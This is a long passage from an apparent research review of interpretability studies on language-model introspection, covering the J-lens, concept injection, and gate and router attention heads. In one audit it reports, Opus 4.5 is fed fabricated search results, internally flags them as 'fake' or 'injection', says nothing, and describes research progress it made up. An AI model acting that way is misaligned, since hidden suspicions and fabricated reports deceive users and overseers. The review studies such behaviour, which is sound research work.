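The result ranks tokens by how strongly the activation tends, across contexts, to make the model output them now or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects on a word's likelihood that are specific to a single text. The logit lens is the same calculation without J. It works about as well in late layers but gives mostly fragments in earlier ones.

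When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Every token has such a direction at each layer (a row of the matrix W_U J), which the researchers call its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to the points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point, and it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third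 of the layers, and in the last few they predict the next token.

### A concept that surfaces when the model is asked

Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They also wrote the start of the reply, including a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to supply the word. This setup, like forced identification in the study by Macar and colleagues, tests whether the model can name an implanted thought, not whether it can detect one.

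Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant", which helpful-only Opus 4 had also often named on clean trials. "Elephant" was already near the top of the J-lens readout at the comma after "If so" in the user's question, before the reply began. The researchers suspected that the model answers partly by looking up what was in the J-space while it read the question.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues added one J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the user's turn. In most trials the model then named the injected concept, but only where its reply called for the content of the thought. Because the vector was added only to the user's turn, attention heads must have carried its influence to that point in the reply. The researchers identified a small set of heads that seem to carry much of this influence.

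They take the timing as a sign that a J-lens vector makes a concept available for report, rather than pushing the model to say a word regardless of context. But the timing could also reflect how open the next word is. Grammar and context nearly fix the next word at most points in a reply, while almost any noun can follow an opening quotation mark. A modest push towards "lightning" might therefore change the output only there, even if the model looked nothing up. Ruling this out would require testing an equally open slot in a reply unrelated to injected thoughts. In a control, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for the first word that came to mind, and the result suggests that the question matters too, at least in that model.

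### The part of a concept vector that the model can name

Gurnee and colleagues also used Lindsey's method to make concept vectors, then split each one into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

The researchers compared the two parts in the injection test and in a simpler one, where the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and names it in one word. If the model was going to say "soccer", they replaced the soccer component of its activations with a rugby component at every position. They chose replacements outside the model's ten most likely answers and counted a success if the replacement rose into the top five.

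| What they exchanged or injected | Successful swaps | Reports of the injected concept |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | In most trials |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | Nearly as often |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% | Few, even at several times the strength |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | Almost none |

The last row shows the clamping control, which tests whether the rest of a concept vector has its small effect by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space again. The researchers held the relevant coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every position and layer. This removed almost all of the effect, so the little that the rest of the vector contributes seems to pass through the J-space.

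These comparisons are less surprising than they look. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so we should expect those directions to influence which word the model says. The researchers also rescaled both parts to the same length. A part with 6.5 per cent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so equalising the lengths enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the rest. The 59 and 5 per cent therefore compare how effective the two kinds of direction are at equal length, not how much each contributes to an ordinary concept vector. The clamp has a similar problem, because J-lens vectors in the last layers are nearly the directions that produce the logits. Holding the "rugby" coordinate fixed there comes close to holding the logit for "rugby" fixed.

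A reasoning test avoids most of this circularity because the swapped concept is a hidden intermediate step, not the answer. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 prompts of this kind, like the spider one, and found a direction for each hidden concept without using the J-lens. Swapping the J-space part of these directions changed the answer to the one that fit the new concept on 61 per cent of prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space coordinates of the hidden concept fixed. The gap is smaller than in the naming test, but it is much better evidence that the J-space is more than a list of words the model is about to output.

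### The same text under different questions

To test whether a question changes what the model represents, the researchers put one of two questions before the same short passage. They asked for either the next word or some property of the text, such as the next word's part of speech. They then applied the J-lens to the tokens of the passage.

In one example, the passage leads up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout anywhere in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions. The word "past" likewise appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Four more passages, on spelling, register, grammatical number and tone, gave the same pattern. The model's next word always fitted the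 property, for instance "colour" after British spelling, so it had the information under both questions, but the name of the property entered the J-space only when the question was about that property.

These six examples are not a statistical test, and a question about parts of speech could elicit grammatical terms whatever the passage says. An experiment on line lengths has better controls. Language models can track the number of characters in a line, which helps them break lines in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with fixed-width lines and set it three tasks. They also replaced the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The results for one passage were as follows.

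| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Same place |
| State the number of characters per line | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

Across eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly almost every time. Numbers were almost absent from the J-space when it only had to continue the text, and most common when it had to use the count for a further step. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the line breaks. The model evidently uses a count that it can't state, and asking about the count produces a second version that it can.

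The J-space can also contain information that the task doesn't depend on. When the model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared there about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author in that language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo as the author. But it continued the text in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. This pattern held in nearly all trials across eight passages.

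The last of these tasks is a form of anomaly detection, and the model succeeded at it even though its J-space indicated the wrong language. If detecting an injection is similar, a model could do it without the J-space and need the J-space only to name the concept. That would fit the separation between detection and naming that Macar and colleagues found, as did Lederman and Mahowald. But Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether models detect injections, because their prefilled reply presupposes detection.

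In the experiment with adjectives, the question comes first, so it can change how the model processes every word of the passage. In most conversations, the question comes afterwards, so it can load a word into the J-space only at later positions. A model asked afterwards how long the lines were could still recover the count from the cache, but it would be working out the answer in response to the question, from states that were not in reportable form when it first read the text.

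### Telling the model what to think about

Instructions can also bring concepts into the J-space. In his aquarium experiment, Lindsey could look only for concepts he had chosen beforehand, whereas the J-lens shows whichever concepts are prominent. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens's top word was "orange" in a range of layers, and elsewhere it was a word such as "thinking" or "imagery". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers. The copied sentence gave no sign of either task.

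The wording of the instruction matters a good deal. The researchers tried five to eight phrasings of each kind of instruction and recorded how often the concept, or the result of the sum, ranked first in the readout at any layer and position.

| Instruction | How often the target tops the readout |
|---|---|
| No mention of it | Almost never |
| Concentrate on it | Most often |
| A bare mention, with no instruction | Only a little less often |
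| Do not think about it | About as often as with a bare mention |
| It is irrelevant to this task | Much less often, but more than never |

Telling a model not to think about something therefore has little effect, but telling it that the thing is irrelevant works fairly well. A third task, silently counting the characters in a line, gave more erratic results. In Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 per cent of the number words matched the true width, depending on the phrasing.

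The strong effect of a bare mention seems to contradict Lindsey, who found that a passing remark about aquariums did little or nothing. But the two studies used different models and different measures. Lindsey measured the average strength of a direction, while Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first even once. A brief appearance at one layer is enough to count, so their measure could make a mention and an instruction look alike even when the instruction has a stronger or longer effect.

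An instruction can also put a word into the J-space that doesn't describe the text accurately. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose by several standard deviations in the readout. A probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value, whereas real Python code moves such probes by three to six. Experiments with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters had similar results.

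This makes the J-lens harder to use as a check on self-reports. If a prompt suggests a state and the model then reports it, the readout may match the report because the prompt produced both. The underlying representation, which the prompt didn't change, could be quite different. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space represents the model's other representations, as Singh and colleagues' definition of introspection requires, or just holds a more accessible copy of the same content.

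### Reactions the model does not voice

The J-lens also showed apparent reactions that nobody had asked for and that the model didn't mention. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices, then prefilled a reply that chose the other. Right after the choice, the word "BUT" in capitals was prominent in the readout, much more than after a prefilled choice that the model agreed with. Yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not preferred, and in nearly all the others it ended its turn. When the prefilled text was a factual error, or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person it was about, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time.

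The model volunteers a correction when the mistake is about the world, but it doesn't mention an apparent disagreement about its own preferences. None of these experiments comes closer to showing a state that goes unreported because the model wasn't asked about it. But nobody then asked the model whether it disagreed, so it is unknown whether it could have reported the objection.

In another audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The J-lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside the results. In its reply, the model mentioned neither the results nor any suspicion, and instead described research progress it had made up.

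The most suggestive case concerns suppressed thoughts. When the researchers told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the concept nearly always entered the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" then appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In a commentary invited by Anthropic, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, with colleagues, compare this with error monitoring in people (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

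If that is right, the model has something like the metacognitive representation that Lindsey's fourth criterion requires. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because they haven't shown that the words result from the failure and not from the instruction. Their data can't easily separate the two, because suppression hardly ever succeeded, leaving few successes to compare with the failures. A prompt that sometimes works, such as the one describing a concept as irrelevant, might produce more successes.

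### Two attempts on open-weight models

Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged their Jacobians over 25 texts instead of 1,000. The original study suggests that 25 is enough.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
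| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Hidden steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Hidden steps in factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda suspects that his own mistakes or the weaker model could explain the failures. He is convinced that models have some shared space for intermediate results, but says he has no good explanation of how an instruction to think about something makes it more prominent. He doesn't list the experiments on the injected thought or the split of concept vectors, which matter most for introspection.

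A forum post from the week the study came out tested the split in Llama-3.3-70B. Its main result agrees with Anthropic's. The model named the J-space part of an injected concept 80 per cent of the time and never named the rest. But the author had to move the boundary between the two parts to get this result. The post defines the J-space part by the strongest directions of the averaged Jacobian. The first attempt used 200 directions, which held 6.1 per cent of a typical concept vector, similar to the share in Claude. With 16 concepts, that attempt gave the reverse result, with the model naming the rest about half the time and never naming the J-space part. The 80 per cent result used 2,000 directions, which the author picked from a range because that boundary separated the two parts most cleanly. The J-space part then held about 30 per cent of the vector.

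If a boundary is chosen because it separates two things well, that separation is poor evidence that they are distinct. The post also uses one fixed set of directions for every concept, while Gurnee and colleagues fitted 16 token vectors to each. The post supports the idea that part of a concept vector is far easier to name than the rest, but not that 6 or 7 per cent is enough.

Two smaller results in the post are still useful. On neutral text, the part of a concept's vector outside the J-space made the concept's word vastly more likely, yet the model never named that concept when asked about injected thoughts. If naming depended only on the vector making its own word more likely, this part should have led the model to name the concept. Random directions inside the J-space raised the probability of "yes" more than the J-space parts of real concepts did, but they didn't lead the model to name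 anything. This is another hint that the J-space matters more for naming than for detection, and another reason to distrust a "yes" when the model doesn't also name the concept.

### What a lens made of single words misses

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can only show concepts that have a one-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine, and "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried a whole-word variant that averages the activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It correctly shows "blackmail" and does equally well on short and long words, while the J-lens gets much worse as words take up more tokens. However, the variant sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the step it is working on.

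This is a serious gap for self-report because a model might need several words to describe a state, such as "something about this is unusual". The model might therefore have been able to report a state even if no word for it appears in the readout. A list of words also doesn't show how they belong together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of one thought or three separate ones.

In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues suggest that the J-space only approximates what the model uses. The tokens "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" each have their own vector, though they mean the same thing. More specific concepts, such as a sheepdog or a dog doing the biting rather than being bitten, may have none. They accept that some representations are privileged, in that the model can report them and reason with them. They are less sure that these representations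 form a single system, because each might become reportable through its own mechanism.

How a question changes what a model can report depends on how content gets into the J-space, which nobody has yet explained. Gurnee and colleagues show that a character count enters the J-space when a question calls for it, but not when the model only has to break a line. They suspect something like selective attention but have not found the components that do the selecting.

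## Attention heads as the route to the report, July to October 2026

When a model answers correctly about an injection that ended before the question began, attention heads must have carried the evidence. A few specialised heads or hundreds of ordinary ones could do this, and the question may or may not affect what they carry. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched Claude's weights for heads that copy reportable content. Zou and colleagues later tested which heads three small open-weight models use to say where an injection happened.

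### Heads that copy reportable content

The product of a head's matrices W_O and W_V determines what the head writes into the stream when it attends to a position. Gurnee and colleagues used this product to score every head in the layers where the J-lens gives meaningful readouts. One score, called gain, measures how strongly the head passes on J-lens vectors compared with random directions. The other, label preservation, measures whether the vectors keep their identity. For example, the head's output for the "spider" vector should point more towards "spider" than towards any other word. A head that copies everything equally well gets no credit for this, because the score is relative to the head's result for random directions.

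They ranked the heads on both scores, judged each head by the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1 per cent broadcast heads. They then repeated the search using other sets of directions, such as the output directions of MLP neurons and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors. Both scores were clearly higher for the heads found with the real J-lens vectors than for those found with any other set.

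To see what these heads do, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero at every position. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Without the broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that stay in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
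| Reports of the injected concept (54% with all heads working) | 9% | No fewer than before |

The fall from 54 to 9 per cent is good evidence that a small set of heads carries an injected concept to the answer. The prefilled reply presupposes detection, so this evidence applies only to naming the concept. The control is also fairly weak, because most randomly chosen heads copy little J-space content. It shows only that removing a random 1 per cent of heads isn't enough to stop the reports.

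The same heads affect how models describe experience. Removing the strongest J-lens directions while a model narrated its stream of consciousness made its language detached and mechanical. Disabling the broadcast heads produced about a third of that change. Removing the J-lens directions had the same effect on descriptions of other people's experiences. These results don't show that the model's descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

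Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find the evidence from the broadcast heads inconclusive. Heads that faithfully carried every reportable representation would suggest the single system these researchers are unsure about, but the published scores are averages. A head that copies a third of the words perfectly and garbles the rest could score about as well as one that copies every word moderately well. This objection matters less to whether the heads are the route to the report, because the injected concept rarely reaches the answer without them.

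The scores leave out the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends and are the part that a cue could change. A broadcast head could copy "lightning" from the injected position under one prompt and not attend to that position under another. Zou and colleagues examined both where heads attend and what they copy.

### Finding the altered word among ten

The researchers tell the model in a system prompt that a researcher may inject a pattern of neural activity into its internal state, and that it must name the affected position or answer "none". They then show it ten labelled words and ask for its final decision. On injected trials, they add a concept vector at one of the ten words, and only the first token of the answer counts.

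They used a separate calibration to choose the best injection layer and strength for each model. The best layer was 3 in Qwen3-4B and 0 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. At the best strengths, the injected vector was three, six and five times as long, respectively, as the activation it was added to, so it obscured most of what the model had stored about the word.

The researchers labelled the words with digits, letters or number words, either in the usual order or shuffled.

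| Model | Correct position, ordered digits | Correct position, shuffled digits | Correct position, mean of six labellings | Correct "none" without an injection, mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 44% | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 36% | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 62% | 66% | 88% |

All three models did far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, but they were tested on unusually easy concepts. The researchers screened nearly the whole English vocabulary of each model, kept the 3,000 words easiest to locate, and then kept the best 300 of those. Qwen located concepts from the bottom of its 3,000 only 1.7 per cent of the time with ordered digits, and Llama and Gemma located theirs about 20 per cent of the time. The models would probably do no better on most other concepts.

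In their controls, neither using a random direction of the same length nor replacing a word was enough to produce these scores, even when the new word named the concept.

### Gate heads

To find the heads involved, Zou and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the same prompt with and without an injection and recorded each head's output at the last position. They then repeated one of the runs, replacing the outputs of selected heads with those recorded in the other. A change in the answer showed that those heads affected it.

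Because several heads may share the signal, Zou and colleagues used training to select 32 heads jointly. In one search, they looked for heads that make the model name a position on clean trials when their outputs are replaced with those from injected trials. In the other, they looked for heads that make the model say "none" on injected trials when their outputs are replaced with those from clean trials. In each model, the two searches shared 16 to 18 of the 32 heads, at least twice as many as expected by chance. They call the heads from both searches gate heads.

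| Trials and change | Answer counted | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, no change | "None" | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| Injected, clean outputs in the gate heads | "None" | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Clean, no change | Any position | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean, injected outputs in the gate heads | Any position | 42% | 69% | 63% |

The researchers selected the heads for having this effect, so some effect was bound to appear in training. The better evidence is that the effect carried over to new concepts, new lists of words and five labellings they hadn't used in the selection. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers also had less effect.

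Calling the 32 heads a "small group" is generous, because although they are about 3 or 4 per cent of all the heads in each model, they are a quarter of the heads in the layers the researchers searched in Llama and Gemma. The selected heads did clearly better than random ones only once the set reached 16 to 32 heads, so no single gate head seems to control the answer.

The gate heads described by Zou and colleagues are also distinct from the gate features described by Macar and colleagues, which are directions in the output of MLPs. Both affect whether a model reports an injection, but nobody has shown that the gate heads feed the gate features.

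### Router heads

Choosing the position takes far fewer heads. For this step, the researchers patched one head at a time, replacing its output on injected trials with its clean output, and counted how many correct answers the model lost. Most heads made almost no difference. The largest losses came from one head in layer 17 of Llama, two in layer 24 of Qwen and two in layer 29 of Gemma, which Zou and colleagues call router heads. In these layers, the residual stream at the last position begins to form separate clusters for the ten injection positions.

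The injection increases a router head's attention to the token after the injected word, typically the "TOKEN" that introduces the next item in the list, rather than to the injected word itself. Heads in lower layers must already have copied a trace of the injection one position to the right, so the information moves between positions at least twice before the answer. An injection in a middle layer might come too late for the first move, which could help explain why Hahami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B located injections well only when they were made in its first few layers.

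The researchers then injected a vector at one word but forced the router heads to put all their attention on the token after a different word. Although nothing had been injected at this second word, Qwen named it on 63 per cent of trials and Llama on 70 per cent. They named the injected word on 2 and 4 per cent. Gemma named the second word on 36 per cent of trials and the injected word on 28 per cent, and with ordered digits the injected word was still named more often. A router head therefore passes on the position it attends to, whether or not anything happened there. The report is correct when the injection has drawn the head's attention to the right position.

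To separate the two groups of heads, Zou and colleagues started from a clean run and replaced the outputs of both groups. They took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another.

| Position the model named | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected in the run that supplied the router heads | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
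| Injected in the run that supplied the gate heads | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each of the other eight, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

The gate heads contribute very little information about location. Llama named their position less often than positions that neither run had used. The router heads can't produce a report on their own. When the researchers supplied injected router outputs but kept the gate heads at their clean values, the models still answered "none" on 54 to 76 per cent of injected trials, even though they had usable information about where the injection was.

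The division between gate and router heads isn't complete, because the router heads also affect how often a model names any position. Adding their injected outputs to those of the gate heads raised position reports on clean trials from 36 to 50 per cent in Qwen and from 43 to 62 per cent in Gemma. But the main result is that whether a model reports a change and where it places that change are causally separable within one answer, a separation that a general shift towards "yes" can't produce.

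### How the gate heads read an injection

At a fixed layer and strength, the models locate some concepts much better than others. The well-located vectors might change the keys and values more, or the gate heads might pick up the changes better. To find out, Zou and colleagues split the change in each head's attention score exactly into two parts. An injection changes the score at position t by

Δs_t = (ΔK_t · q′ + K_t · Δq) / √d

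where q′ is the query at the last position on the injected trial, K_t is the clean key at position t, ΔK_t and Δq are the changes that the injection causes, and d is the size of the head's space. The key term, ΔK_t · q′, measures how strongly the query responds to the altered keys. The query term, K_t · Δq, measures the effect of the altered query on the unaltered keys.

Removing the key term from the gate heads lowered correct answers from 48 to 32 per cent in Qwen and from 84 to 58 per cent in Gemma. Removing the query term lowered them by less than 5 points in Qwen and less than 1 in Gemma. Both effects were small in Llama. The injection therefore affects attention mainly by changing the keys.

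The researchers next broke the key changes down into components and compared 100 well-located concepts with 100 poorly located ones.

| Well-located concepts relative to poorly located ones | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the leading key change | 1.22 times | 1.08 times | 1.14 times |
| How strongly the query responds to it | 1.80 times | 1.20 times | 1.55 times |
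| Resulting rise in the score at the right position | 5.31 times | 1.76 times | 2.34 times |

The two groups' queries are almost equally long, so the difference in the middle row comes from direction. The key change for a well-located concept is more closely aligned with the query. Its effect also falls more consistently on the right position, which is why the ratios in the last row are larger than the product of the other two.

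Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a modest difference in direction can matter a lot. If a position has weight a before the injection and no other score changes, its new weight is

a · exp(Δs) / (a · exp(Δs) + 1 − a)

Suppose a position has 5 per cent of a head's attention, and two hypothetical vectors each change its key by the same amount, enough to make Δs 5 if the change pointed exactly along the query. If the cosine between the change and the query is 0.4, Δs is 2 and the weight rises to 28 per cent. If the cosine is 0.1, Δs is 0.5 and the weight rises only to 8 per cent. In Qwen's gate heads, Zou and colleagues measured an average Δs of 1.70 for well-located concepts and 0.32 for poorly located ones, which would raise the same position's weight to 22 and 7 per cent. In Llama the two groups would end up nearly equal, at 9 and 7 per cent.

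A head must also copy something useful from the position. When the researchers cancelled the changes in the values, correct answers fell from 48 to 4 per cent in Qwen and from 84 to 14 per cent in Gemma. Cancelling only the shift in attention lowered them to 39 and 74 per cent. The two effects can't be fully separated, because an altered value matters more when attention has moved towards it. Here too, the well-located concepts differed from the others more in alignment than in size. Subtracting the five leading components from each gate head reduced correct answers nearly as much as cancelling all the value changes, so a few components carry most of the useful information.

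Llama is an exception. After the researchers removed every change that the injection had caused in the outputs of 32 gate heads, Llama still named the right position on 50 per cent of trials, down from 69. After the same operation, Qwen did so on 1 per cent and Gemma on 3 per cent. Much of the evidence in Llama must reach the answer by other routes, possibly through heads that the search missed.

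The comparison between concepts also has a selection problem. The researchers analysed heads from the gate-on selection, which they had trained on trials in which the model correctly located an easy concept, so they would naturally find heads whose queries suit such concepts. The alignment is real, but it doesn't show that poor alignment causes the model to locate some concepts poorly. Zou and colleagues suggest changing the alignment directly, which would test this.

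### Whether a cue could act through the query

A question can change the query without changing the injection, and the same formula shows how large the effect could be. In the invented example, a different question might rotate the query and lower the cosine from 0.4 to 0.1. The head's attention to the altered position would then fall from 28 to 8 per cent, and less of the concept would reach the answer.

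A better-aligned query would also explain how detection could rise without more false positives, a pattern that greater readiness to say yes explains poorly. On a clean trial, ΔK is zero, so the query has nothing extra to pick up. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found roughly this pattern in one model, when a document about introspection greatly increased the effect of a cached injection. But a weaker default "no" could also explain their result.

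The small effect of the query term in Zou and colleagues' analysis is not evidence against the hypothesis, because Δq is the change that the *injection* makes to the query. A cue would change the query on both clean and injected trials, so its influence would appear in the key term, where the whole query multiplies ΔK.

Their experiments don't test the hypothesis either. The researchers varied the labels and their order, but every prompt in the main task explained that an injection was possible and asked for its position. They left free-form and unprompted reports to later research, so it is unknown whether the gate heads respond to an injection when the model is doing something else.

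Shuffling the labels made a surprising difference on clean trials. Llama correctly answered "none" 70 per cent of the time with the digits in order, but only 13 per cent of the time with the same digits shuffled. There were only 30 clean prompts for each labelling, but a fall from 21 correct answers to 4 is far too large to be chance. Shuffling the number words lowered Llama's score from 93 to 27 per cent and Gemma's from 97 to 50.

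On trials with no injection, shuffling the labels made Llama much more likely to report a change that hadn't happened, though this formatting detail has no bearing on introspection. How well a head detects an injection can't explain this, since there was none to detect. On injected trials, the same shuffling halved the number of correct answers. The heads could have located the altered position less often, or they could have located it and the model then gave the wrong label. The labels appear among the ten words, so shuffling them changes the stored keys and values as well as the query.

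If changing the order of ten digits can change the false-positive rate by 57 points, a rise in detection under a new prompt is weak evidence about attention heads unless the false-positive rate on clean trials is also reported for that prompt.

The same gate heads seem to stay involved when the wording of the answer changes. The researchers selected them with ordered digits only, but patching them moved the answers in the expected direction in all 18 combinations of model and labelling. Lindsey's conjecture that different requests engage different heads concerns a much larger change, from repeating a sentence to reporting a thought, and remains untested.

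### One head or many

Macar and colleagues' finding that no single head is critical for detection is compatible with these results. They injected at the answering position, where the model may not need attention, and they tested heads one at a time, which would probably have missed the gate heads too. The router heads do matter individually, but they select a position, and the model in that test never had to report a position.

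Attention may still have contributed in that test. Macar and colleagues estimated each layer's contribution to detection by summing over all its features. Attention in layer 39, just after the injection, and in layer 61, the last layer, made clear positive contributions for several concepts. This method can add up many small effects that no single replacement would reveal. But replacing a whole attention layer's output had hardly changed detection, so the estimate is weak evidence that the model needs any particular layer of heads.

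Outside transformers, the route need not involve heads at all. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, studied Mamba models, which have no attention. A Mamba layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

In a Mamba layer, the output at each token depends on C_t s_t, where s_t is the recurrent state and C_t determines what the layer reads from it. Wang and Reid fitted a version of the J-lens to these states. In Mamba-2, it recovered the hidden steps of a problem better than a J-lens on the residual stream did, in all six kinds of task. Changing only the recurrent state could also change which member of a category a model named. But in reasoning tasks, the edited models often output the inserted concept instead of the answer that follows from it, so some of the edits may only have made a word more likely.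 Since C_t can vary with the input, a later question could in principle change what a Mamba model reads from its state, much as a query changes what a transformer reads from earlier tokens.

### Computation shared by decisions and self-reports

Tracing the effect of an injected vector through to a model's answer shows that the vector caused the report. Ordinary self-descriptions have no injected vector to trace, and a model's account of how it makes a choice could be true without depending on whatever produces the choice. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked in the model's computation for a sign that the account does depend on it.

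The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious or historical characters, for example, picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had five hidden weights, set at random, for attributes like noise and price. The training examples contained only choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't work out the answer from common sense.

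The model learned to make good choices before it could describe them. At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. At a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report.

Part of the change was in where the model stored the preferences. The training added small matrices, called an adapter, to every layer and left the original weights fixed. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer and found that the later checkpoint relied on layers 5 or 6 places lower than the earlier one did. They then tried to produce the same change in Qwen3-14B, which reported poorly when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. They suggest that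 a preference has to be available early enough for the model's existing reporting mechanisms to use it. This fits with the finding that transformers have difficulty reporting states that form late.

The researchers then compared the computation behind choices with the computation behind reports. They trained more adapters in 32 pairs, each pair on one new character. They added one adapter from each pair to the early checkpoint, where the reports were inaccurate, and the other to the late checkpoint, where the reports were accurate. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates.

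The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate group, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate group, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. A causal test supported the estimates. The researchers switched on only the matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as inaccurate ones to recover the same share.

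This is useful evidence that an accurate report can draw on the same learned parts as the behaviour it describes. It is much less reliable as a test of an individual model, because the two groups overlap. Every accurate reporter in this comparison was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate reporter on the early one, so some of the difference in similarity could come from other changes between the checkpoints.

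Atkinson and colleagues say little about attention heads. They do not score heads separately, and their adapters alter both attention and MLPs. The model makes the choice and gives the report in different conversations, so no head can carry information from one to the other. Each time, the model has to work from the character's name and the attributes. The result is therefore evidence that the choice and the report share computation, not that the model looks up an earlier state.

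The way the model answered also mattered. In one run, the researchers let the model reason before it reported, without having trained it to do so. Its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training and didn't go through the early collapse. The model could apparently still report a preference after writing out its reasoning, even when it couldn't state that preference immediately. It might have imagined a few choices and inferred the weights from them. Requiring an immediate answer rules out this kind of self-simulation.
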